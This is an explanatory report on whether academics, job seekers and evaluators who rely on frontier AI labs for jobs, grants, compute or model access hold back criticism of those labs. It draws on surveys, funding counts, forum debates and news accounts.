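# Self-censorship among academics, job seekers and evaluators who depend on frontier AI labs

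## Who depends on the labs, and what would count as self-censorship?

Self-censorship means withholding a view or finding that one would otherwise state, without being ordered to, because one expects bad consequences. It can arise wherever one party controls what another needs, not only among citizens who fear their government. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a plausible place to look for it. Many of the outsiders best placed to judge frontier labs, the few companies that develop the most capable general AI models, also want jobs, grants, computing power or permission to use a model from them.

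Governments, journalists and customers learn much of what they know about frontier AI labs from outsiders who depend on those labs, so it matters whether dependence makes them hold back. These outsiders include students, academics, researchers at non-profits, and third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test a lab's models or review its safety claims. The research institute Epoch AI tracks five of the leading labs in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026): OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which many sources still call xAI.

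### What outsiders need from the labs

Jobs matter most to doctoral students and other early-career researchers. In 2024, 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who entered industry, academia or government chose industry, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. The split between industry and academia was nearly even in 2010. Industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022, then fell because other sectors hired more new PhDs. Industry took 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia went from 79 to 145.

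The newest figures, which cover all computing doctorates, suggest that industry's share has recovered. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which draws on PhD-granting departments in the United States and Canada, found that 61.7% of new US doctorates with a known outcome went to industry and 32.2% to academia. Among the 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025.

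In these counts, "industry" includes every private employer, so the frontier labs hire only some of these graduates. But people can depend on a lab that never hires them, because one opening gives every serious applicant a reason for caution.

Industry jobs also pay well. Economists followed 42,000 US AI researchers over two decades, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Researchers who moved permanently from academia to industry saw their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also wrote 65% fewer papers a year, so the move reduces their contribution to public debate.

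Research money matters to academics and non-profit groups, and here the labs have the most competition, since governments, universities and charitable foundations also fund research. Public money has become harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 and that its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. The paper also describes a widening gap between departments. Research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while at the 10th and 25th percentiles it barely moved. A company grant is presumably hardest to refuse, or to put at risk, in a department with little other funding.

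Compute credits are free or discounted computing power or model access that companies give researchers. Academics seek them because they have little computing power of their own. In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general models that other systems are built on, also used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, so a small number of projects used far more.

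Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre GPU, at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, had about 615,000. These totals are not directly comparable with one academic's four chips, because OpenAI also serves around a billion users and used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training. An older comparison between whole institutions comes from Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), who noted in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000.

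The labs do not have a monopoly on chips, however. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it, up from 63% in early 2024. A researcher with money can rent from one of these five companies, though Google and Meta run frontier labs themselves and the other three rent chips to OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers can also get computing time from a US public programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Its pilot supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run the pilot's permanent successor.

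Model access has no such substitutes, since only OpenAI can let someone test an unreleased OpenAI model. Access ranges from the ordinary paid service, which almost anyone can buy, to unreleased versions and versions with the safeguards removed. Evaluators need these restricted versions most, and they come with contracts. Academics can turn to open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and research follows what is available. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) counted 65 papers studying Google's open language model BERT at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, more than three times as many as in 2019. But an open model is a poor substitute when the question is how a company's closed product behaves.

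### Silence that is not self-censorship

Suppose a lab publishes a safety test with a gap in it, and no outsider writes about the gap. Self-censorship is only one of several possible reasons. The cases below are invented.

A doctoral student censors herself if she notices the gap, drafts a post about it, and deletes the draft because she is applying to the lab. Nobody asked her to be quiet, and she would have published the post if she weren't applying.

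An evaluator finds the same gap but has agreed not to publish without the company's approval, and the company refuses. This is contractual silence, because the evaluator is willing to speak but is bound by the agreement.

A lab runs a fellowship for outside researchers, and none of the fellows objects to the test. The people who would have objected never applied because they thought the lab was reckless. No fellow is holding anything back, so their silence is a selection effect rather than self-censorship.

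Finally, a professor reads the test, sees the gap, and concludes that it doesn't affect the result. He may be wrong, but he agrees with the lab and isn't hiding anything.

In practice the categories overlap. Someone who signed a vague confidentiality clause may, to be safe, also avoid subjects it doesn't cover, and that extra caution is self-censorship. The professor who sincerely agrees with the lab may hold a grant from it, which gives him a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias his judgement whether or not it does. Even if the grant did shape his opinion, he isn't withholding it, so remedies that protect people who speak out would do nothing for him.

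Two further explanations involve people who never reach a critical finding. The first is that they lack the means. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics will play a smaller part in scrutinising large models because they lack compute, and Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make a related point about proprietary models, which universities struggle to examine or reproduce. The second is that companies can influence which areas get attention even if they censor nothing, as David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, observes in CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?* A researcher who spends five years on a topic that a company likes may never look at a safety test.

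### When speaking is worth the risk

The basic reasoning behind self-censorship fits in one line. A person speaks if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit to that person of speaking, p is the chance, as the person believes it to be, of losing something as a result, and L is what that thing is worth.

Here is the doctoral student's decision with invented numbers. Publishing the post is worth $2,000 to her, counting the professional credit and the satisfaction of having said it. The lab job would pay $200,000 a year more than her next-best option, and she expects to stay three years, so L is $600,000. She estimates p by multiplying three probabilities: a 20% chance of an offer if she says nothing, a 50% chance that someone involved in hiring sees the post, and a 20% chance that it then loses her the offer. That makes p 2% and the expected loss $12,000, which is six times the benefit, so she deletes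 the draft.

The result is not very sensitive to her guesses, because she would publish only if she believed the risk was below one in 300 ($2,000 / $600,000). The pay gap is invented but not outlandish. Klyman and colleagues put average pay at $113,000 for a US computer science professor in 2024 and $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta.

A tenured professor who has no interest in leaving and receives $20,000 in compute credits from the lab would face an expected loss of $400 from the same post at the same 2% risk, so he would publish it. If this reasoning is right, silence should be most common among people with a lot to lose and little standing of their own. The student could also leave out the lab's name. That would halve the benefit to $1,000, but she thinks it would cut the risk to one in 1,000 and the expected loss to $600. She publishes the vaguer version,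 so self-censorship can produce a blander paper as well as silence.

The formula counts a 2% chance of losing a career as 2% of the loss. Most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid that risk, so the formula understates the pressure to stay silent. It also ignores that a lab might like a candidate better for finding a real flaw, since doing so shows skill. If she believes this, the loss shrinks or becomes a gain.

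Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) develop a fuller version in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*. Their model has a single authority, which may be a government or a corporation, and a population whose members differ in boldness and in how much they want to dissent. The authority chooses how much dissent to tolerate, how closely to watch, and how severely to punish. If it tolerates nothing and punishes every offence equally, a person in the model speaks out when B > p × L, where B is the person's boldness multiplied by the dissent they want to express, L is the severity of the punishment, and p rises with surveillance and the strength of the dissent.

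In the model, a punishment that never happens can also silence everyone. Daymude and colleagues find that for any population, there is a policy that produces complete self-censorship: tolerate nothing, observe everything, and threaten a penalty larger than the highest B in the population. Nobody speaks, so the authority never has to punish anybody. The result depends on everyone believing the threat and on perfect surveillance, and an AI lab has nothing close to perfect surveillance. But much less is enough to silence the student. Suppose the lab's recruiters never read blog posts and the true risk is zero, but she and her classmates believe it is 2%. None of them publishes, so none of them learns that the risk is zero.

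Therefore, if nobody can name a critic whom a lab has punished, that is only weak evidence that the labs tolerate criticism, because critics may have kept quiet.

Beliefs about risk can change behaviour on their own. Daymude and colleagues cite the immediate fall in traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics after the press revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. The penalties for reading those articles had not changed. This example involves a state and its citizens, so it may not apply to companies and job applicants.

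A second reason to expect too little criticism would hold even if everyone judged the risks correctly. Suppose the student's post would lead the lab to fix its test, and the fix is worth $1 million to the public, or one dollar each to a million people. That benefit far exceeds her expected loss of $12,000, but she gains only $2,000 and bears the whole loss herself. Economists call this kind of criticism a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed to it, so people supply less of it than they collectively want. Each classmate who spotted the gap would also prefer that someone else write the post. Academic credit narrows the difference between the private and public benefit, since a professor gains citations and reputation from a critical paper, but those are still worth less to him than the paper is to the public.

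### Why silence is hard to observe

Self-censorship is hard to prove because an investigator has to know what the person would have said otherwise, and usually only that person knows. The fear that stopped them from criticizing a lab can also stop them from admitting that they held back. From outside, a student who stays silent out of fear looks the same as a professor who says nothing because they agree with the lab.

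The available evidence overcomes these problems to varying degrees. The strongest evidence comes from cases documented by something concrete, such as a contract, an email, a revoked account or a draft with a passage struck out. A good record can establish what happened and sometimes why, but not how often it happens, because cases come to light when somebody talks, and the most effective silencing also stops people from disclosing it.

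Comparisons of funded and unfunded work come next. They cover many papers and look at what researchers published, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or candour. If company-funded papers reach friendlier conclusions, the funding may have influenced them, or the company may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it. Comparing the same authors before and after they took the money is therefore stronger evidence than comparing different authors.

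Researchers can use surveys to ask directly about motive, and anonymity makes an honest answer less risky. Surveys are weaker evidence than comparisons because they measure what people say about their own conduct. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply, and a question like "have you ever held back?" will pick up trivial acts of tact as well as suppressed findings.

Individual testimony is the weakest evidence of how common self-censorship is, because one account can't be generalized and only people willing to talk give one. But it is the only kind of evidence in which someone explains, step by step, how a particular sentence came to be left out.

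## Do people who want a job at a lab avoid criticising it?

Several people who work on AI safety have written that the hope of a lab job keeps their colleagues from criticising labs, but almost none of them say this about themselves. There seems to be no public first-hand account in which an applicant names the criticism they withheld and the job they wanted.

### The argument of May 2024

The fullest account is a May 2024 comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, posted shortly after several safety staff had left OpenAI. In *Akash's Shortform*, Orpheus16, whose account was then named Akash, called criticism of the labs an "under-incentivized public good". He thought society would gain a lot if more people evaluated the labs' plans, objected in public when a lab broke a commitment, and took their concerns to journalists and policymakers, but that the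 people who did this got little for it.

His explanation is that a large fraction of people entering AI safety hope to work at a lab one day, because the labs are building the technology and offer high pay and prestige. They believe that a reputation for criticising the labs would ruin their chances. So the only people who criticise the labs strongly are those who have already decided to do without a job there.

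It is plausible that people who want a job at a lab avoid criticising it, because labs offer high pay and research resources. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The forum post *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that many kinds of safety research benefit from direct access to frontier models and from the labs' computing power. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, although some lab employees report having little more access than academics do.

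Orpheus16 thought that people expected criticism of a lab to damage their reputation and that they were right. He gave no example of a lab imposing this penalty, and the expectation alone would be enough to keep people silent.

His conclusion is harder to accept as it stands, because people who think the labs are reckless often don't want to work at one, and this selection effect would produce the same pattern. The timing of criticism helps to tell the two explanations apart. If fear was keeping someone quiet, their criticism should begin soon after they rule out the job, whereas someone who never wanted the job should have been critical all along.

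Most of the critics whom Orpheus16 praised by name were people or groups that had doubted the labs for years, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which looks like selection. Two others, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, had just left OpenAI, and their public criticism came as they left. That looks more like release from a constraint, but the constraint was on employees, and job applicants are in a different position.

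### Friends, status and "good judgment"

Orpheus16 did not think that jobs explained everything. He wrote that people underestimate the labs' "soft power", especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that he became much better at evaluating the labs after spending time with people in London and Washington who had fewer ties to them. He conceded that someone moving from London or Washington to the Bay Area might feel the same. His opinion changed when he was among different people, which is not quite self-censorship because he hadn't been suppressing that opinion in California.

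According to an article in Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. The article's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting tensions in good faith.

Orpheus16 also raised the issue of status, saying that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and that supplies much of AI safety's funding and staff, had labelled the more outspoken groups "unilateralist", "not serious" and "untrustworthy". He accepted that many of the doubts about these groups were genuine, but complained that people voiced them more loudly when a group openly criticised the labs.

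He said people in the field prize "good judgment" when they hand out jobs and status. In his view, because nobody can define it precisely, people become afraid to disagree with mainstream views, especially those that the labs or the field's largest funder endorse. This could happen in hiring. A candidate's opinion of the company doesn't affect her score on a coding test, but an interviewer assessing her judgment may sincerely see a harsh blog post as a sign of poor judgment, without wishing to punish her. A candidate who doesn't know which opinions will count against her has a reason to keep quiet about all the doubtful ones.

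Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticised the labs under his own name and ran AI Lab Watch, a site that rated them on safety, accepted the point about soft power and some of the point about jobs. He wrote that people often don't criticise the labs publicly because they worry about bad effects on themselves, their organisation or people associated with them. So a researcher who will never apply to a lab may still keep quiet for the sake of a colleague who will.

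But he disagreed with much of the rest. He wished Orpheus16 would think of the work as evaluation more than criticism, since it ought to follow the truth and credit the labs for what they do well. He didn't understand the complaint about good judgment. He reported that senior safety people's response to AI Lab Watch had been overwhelmingly positive, though he noted that he would naturally hear more from supporters. He also thought most of the criticism of Conjecture, one of the outspoken groups, was deserved.

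Orpheus16 answered that AI Lab Watch got a warm reception partly because it didn't threaten the labs' interests, least of all those of Anthropic, which led its ratings. He said effective altruists respond better to a detailed scorecard than to an attack on the whole approach, such as an argument against responsible scaling policies (the labs' own promises to add safeguards as their models become more capable). If he is right, the risk depends on the type of criticism. A student could safely report that a lab had scored six out of ten on some measure, but would risk more by arguing that the measure was a distraction.

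He also thought that criticising the labs had become less taboo over the previous year, so the situation was already changing in 2024. The whole exchange comes from one small community, and most academics who study AI have no connection with it.

### Testimony since 2024

Later accounts from the same community repeat the claim about jobs but add little evidence for it. *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum after Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the funder Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic. The post speculates that many safety advocates quietly hope to work at Anthropic or another lab and "will not publicly denounce a future employer". One reader, who disclaimed any inside knowledge, replied that many people in the community may be quiet for a simpler reason. They think Anthropic is less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe, so they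 have less to object to.

Some people change their minds in the labs' favour for reasons unrelated to fear. For example, awestover once criticised Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of an AI disaster at around 25% and is building the technology anyway. In a later post, *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, awestover calls this focus on Anthropic a mistake, arguing that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams and a better safety culture, so it is better for people who are determined to build more capable AI to do it there.

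The clearest claim of deliberate restraint comes from Brangus, who writes in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* that many people in AI safety have told him they consciously criticise the labs less in public to keep good relationships with them. This is second-hand, and Brangus is critical of the labs, but he is reporting what several people said about their own conduct. The motive he describes is access to the labs' models, sometimes before release, and the expectation of working with the labs later, rather than a job.

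Brangus adds that praise can mislead as much as silence does. He sometimes praises Anthropic for a specific good decision because he wants its employees to see him as reasonable. He says employees sometimes use such praise as evidence that the company is great. If others praise Anthropic for the same reason, outsiders will overestimate how much the field approves of it.

People can also fear retaliation after they leave a lab. A former OpenAI employee would speak to Transformer only anonymously for this reason. He described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. OpenAI could no longer fire him, but he presumably still had a career to protect.

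Some people face social pressure not to work at the labs. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, complains that effective altruists were judging one another for taking lab jobs. The writer recalls a stranger at a party berating them merely for saying that they worked on AI. One commenter replied that he respected people less for working on the most advanced systems, and didn't want them as members in good standing without a very good reason. Among people like this, criticising a lab may improve someone's reputation. A student in such a circle has more to gain from speaking out than one whose classmates all admire the labs, which could offset some of the professional risk.

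Chandar and Frazier (2026), scholars at Stanford and the University of Texas, considered working at the labs and declined. Both have seen friends and colleagues leave university posts. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, they worry that expertise is collecting in what they call the "Silicon Tower", where people work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. The median researcher at OpenAI has AI agents doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. As professors and students move to the labs, society may lose the people it needs to govern what the labs build.

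A professor who takes the job also stops being an independent outsider. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz says current lab staff are discouraged from talking about whether AI could cause human extinction, mainly by cultural pressure and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, a lab can remove a critic from public debate by hiring her, even if she spoke freely while applying. Chandar and Frazier are free of this pressure because they turned lab jobs down, but their two cases can't show how their colleagues behave while an offer is still open.

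### Have labs turned critics away?

The best-known case suggests that labs do not always penalise criticism. Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's long-term safety work, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic before the end of the month. But he was one of the most senior people in his field and had criticised a competitor of the company that hired him, so his case is only limited evidence that a student could criticise Anthropic and then work there. Dan Hendrycks is another partial counterexample. He was already advising Elon Musk's xAI when Orpheus16 listed the Center for AI Safety, which he directs, among the labs' open critics.

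Whether criticising one lab harms a person's chances of a job at the others depends on how separate the labs are. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem, in which companies invest in one another, buy each other's services and hire from the same small pool of researchers. A bad reputation could spread quickly among such companies. But they also compete hard for staff, and one may be glad to hire someone who has embarrassed a rival.

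The labs don't hold a grudge against everyone who leaves. Axios relays a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was returning to OpenAI only days after she announced her departure from the start-up. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, notes that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, while Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, went to Anthropic. These moves show that the labs will hire people who have worked for a competitor, but they aren't evidence of how the labs treat public critics.

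No applicant appears to have shown publicly that a frontier lab rejected them or withdrew an offer because of their criticism. This is limited reassurance, because employers rarely explain rejections and the labs reject most applicants, so a critic who was turned down would usually have no way of knowing why. Complaining about the rejection would also add to the reputation the critic was worried about.

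No frontier lab appears to have published a policy on hiring its critics. The nearest thing is in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), where an OpenAI spokesperson says that the company has a lot of debate internally and that this is a good thing. The remark is about employees, and it would be easy for a lab to state that public criticism doesn't count against applicants.

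Applicants can see how the labs treat their own employees, but the signals are hard to read. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that there are limits to the dissent it will accept. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin says that all three were safety researchers and that the company gave each of them a different, weak reason that looked like a pretext. OpenAI later said that there had been a bigger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was, and the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggests that the firings began with a leak investigation. A student deciding whether to publish a critical post can't find out whether the three were fired for a leak or for their opinions, and may well assume the latter.

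### Who has the bargaining power?

Labs may well need researchers more than researchers need any one lab. Curi reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, along with loose rules that let them criticise rivals and post their opinions on X. Some researchers used this freedom to openly criticise a pro-AI political group, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their top researchers.

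Brookings' *Researchers united*, by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that the people who build the technology may hold more power in the industry than chief executives. It cites researchers who have opposed military contracts and asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own company. Wiblin thinks campaigns against the labs work partly because the companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people.

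Competition between labs for researchers probably does not protect juniors who criticise a lab. A star researcher with offers of $5 million and $4.8 million a year from two labs risks $200,000 by annoying the first, or 4% of her pay. A new graduate choosing between a lab at $320,000 and a university at $120,000 risks the same amount, but for him it is more than 60% of his pay. The star is also harder to replace. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI safety, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS is not a lab, but its applications give an idea of how many capable people are competing to enter the field. When a lab has hundreds of good candidates for a post, it gives up little by rejecting one whose blog criticises it.

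Most of the evidence of researchers' power also concerns people who already have the job. Jacob Coxon's case shows how little of that power may be visible from outside. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Alberto, he had never before spoken publicly about his fears, and the post drew 140 million views. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), which carries an AFP interview with him, reports that he now plans to work for a non-profit. His case passes the timing test because he criticised the companies as he resigned. Mowshowitz sees a wider pattern in which the most worried employees feel they have to resign before they can talk.

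Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic, and Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition about pacing the frontier. So Orpheus16's claim that only people who have given up on the labs make strong criticisms no longer holds for current staff. It might still hold for applicants, because a lab can ignore one application without anyone noticing but can't easily fire 1,000 people.

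A job candidate's general warnings about AI may also be poor evidence that they feel free to criticise a lab. Wiblin notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so a candidate who says AI might be catastrophic is agreeing with him. It would take more nerve to write, as Wiblin does, that a bill Anthropic has been privately promoting would make it extremely hard for anyone to stop a dangerous training run. Nobody seems to have compared how willing applicants are to make each kind of statement.

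The events of 2026 could have changed what applicants believe. Mowshowitz calls them a "preference cascade", in which people who had hidden an opinion discover that others share it and speak up, which encourages more people to do the same. Testimony from 2024 overstates students' current fear if they now think criticism is normal, but understates it if they paid more attention to the firings at OpenAI.

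### What a study would need to measure

No published study appears to have tested whether wanting a job at a lab makes people criticise the labs less, or whether the labs penalise applicants who have criticised them.

Researchers could estimate how many people hold back with a list experiment, a survey method for sensitive questions. Half of the respondents would see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus a fifth: "I have held back criticism of an AI lab because I might want to work there." If the first group averaged 1.8 and the second 2.1, the difference would suggest that about 30% had held back, and no individual would have to admit it. The margin of error would be wide, around 12 percentage points either way with 500 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item.

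Testing whether labs penalise critics would be harder. Economists detect discrimination by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ in one respect, which here would be a critical blog post. If 5% of ordinary applicants got an interview and criticism halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 applications of each type to detect the difference reliably. The few frontier labs would probably notice 1,800 invented candidates, particularly because recruiters can check real candidates' publications and references.

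In a cheaper design, real volunteers from training programmes and PhD courses could report when they applied to labs and heard back, and researchers could compare those dates with the dates of the volunteers' public posts. If self-censorship is common, people should criticise a lab less in the months before they apply to it and more again after a rejection, while posting about other subjects as often as before.

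## Does company money change what academics study and say?

Technology companies pay for a minority of academic AI research, including some of the most cited. Nobody appears to have compared the conclusions of company-funded AI papers with those of independent ones, so it is unknown whether the money affects what the papers conclude. Medical researchers have made this comparison in their own field many times, and they usually find that company-funded studies are more favorable to the company's product.

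Company money can affect research in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a professor who studies medical chatbots accepts a $100,000 grant from a lab. She is now exposed to the lab's money, but her work may not have changed. If the grant leads her to drop a study of how often chatbots mislead patients and work on making them faster instead, it has changed her topic. If she runs the study, finds that 5% of the answers are dangerous, and sincerely calls this acceptable when she would have called it alarming without the grant, the money has changed her conclusion. She censors herself only if she thinks the rate is alarming and leaves that out of the paper.

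Most studies of AI measure exposure, because researchers list grants on their CVs and thank funders in their papers.

### How much company money reaches academics?

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted company money during graduate study and any past job at a company, including internships, the share with a tie rose to 84%.

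The other 118 professors published too little about their funding to be classified. The true figure would be 29% if none of them had a company grant and 73% if all of them did. The Abdallas also warn that elite universities attract more of this money than others, so their figures don't apply to academics in general. They collected the data around 2020, before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed.

Their most quoted result concerns professors who had written about the ethics of AI. Of the 33 whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received company grants and 32 had some kind of tie to the companies. But 48 of the 83 AI professors with known funding, also 58%, had received company grants, so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers for funding.

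Counting papers gives lower figures for company funding than counting people, because a professor with one company grant also writes papers that the grant didn't pay for. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the papers by purely academic teams mentioned a company in their acknowledgements, with no clear trend over time.

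*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, using funding records from the publication database Scopus. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers, public or non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest named no funder.

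Company-funded papers were also more likely to be highly cited. About 12% were, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company money may help papers succeed, or companies may pick researchers who would have succeeded anyway.

The newest count suggests that direct ties to companies have weakened since ChatGPT appeared. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite foundation models. Only 2.6% relied entirely on private funders, and another 12.2% combined private and public money. Private funders include charitable foundations, so the companies' share is smaller still. The share of computer science papers with a company co-author fell from 19.2% in 2018–2022 to 9.1% in 2023–2025.

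All these counts measure exposure. They don't reveal what any of the money did.

### Ties that readers can't see

The paper counts depend on researchers disclosing who paid them, and a study of another field suggests that many don't. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the journals' disclosure periods. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles mentioned one.

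Even 49% is probably too low. When the team compared public funding records with the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If public records of AI researchers' funding are equally incomplete, the 10% that Gnewuch and Ruas found could be a serious underestimate, but nobody seems to have run the same check in their field.

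AI researchers have rarely declared conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than ten thousand of their papers for an explicit conflict-of-interest statement and found three. The omission doesn't always hide funding, since a team that thanks Google for a grant has disclosed that grant. But such acknowledgements cover only the money behind that paper, and leave out consulting, shares in a start-up and earlier grants.

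These ties matter most when academics advise governments. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that policies that commit governments heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) pointed out that the article didn't mention that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. The critics argued that policymakers might have read the article very differently had they known about these ties.

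The seventeen don't seem to have published a direct reply. A note added to the article in October 2024 says that several authors had affiliations the article didn't list and that it reflected only their personal views. The note doesn't name those authors or the companies.

The critics' complaint about disclosure is fair, but the case is weak evidence of whether the ties shaped the argument. The other twelve authors signed the same text, which also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, measures companies don't always welcome. Casper and colleagues were also on the opposite side of the dispute, since they think demanding too much evidence delays the rules that would produce it.

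Companies are also present at the conferences where academics discuss the harms of AI. The Abdallas found that all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent affiliation with a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on financial services that featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Google sponsored the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which specialises in the social effects of algorithms, in all three years that the Abdallas checked, and Microsoft and Facebook each sponsored it in two.

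Some FAccT participants worried about company influence. In a survey described in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one respondent wanted the community to be more careful about giving researchers from big companies key positions. Another thought that companies could adopt parts of the research in ways that barely helped the people affected and gave the companies a false sense of legitimacy. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a separate study by Young and colleagues (2022) as reporting conflicts of interest in the conference's peer review. The sponsorship figures show exposure to company money, but neither they nor the survey identify a paper that came out differently because of it.

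### What gets studied

A company can change what a field knows without changing anyone's opinion, by funding researchers whose interests and methods already suit it and otherwise leaving them alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection".

Suppose 100 researchers study online misinformation and each writes one paper a year. Half study why people share false stories, and half study how a platform's design spreads them. A platform then funds 20 researchers in the first half, so each of those 20 can write two papers a year. The first half now produces 70 papers and the second produces 50, so the proportion of papers about users' behaviour rises from 50% to 58%, even though nobody has changed their mind or held anything back.

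Social media research shows a similar pattern. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their 295 articles into five topics, articles with company ties were over-represented in research on who shares misinformation and under-represented in research on the dynamics of platforms. Ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. The team says it can't prove that company money redirected anyone's research. It may be easier for a company to collaborate on experiments with headlines than on studies of its own algorithm.

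The evidence that company money shifts research topics is thinner in AI. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) classified 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The companies concentrated on testing and aligning models before release, while academics did most of the work on bias. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use.

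This study compares research by employer rather than by funder, so it shows what companies themselves choose to study. It also suggests that academics neglect much the same subjects. One reason could be that only the companies have records of how people use their products. That lack of access would hinder university teams even if they took no company money.

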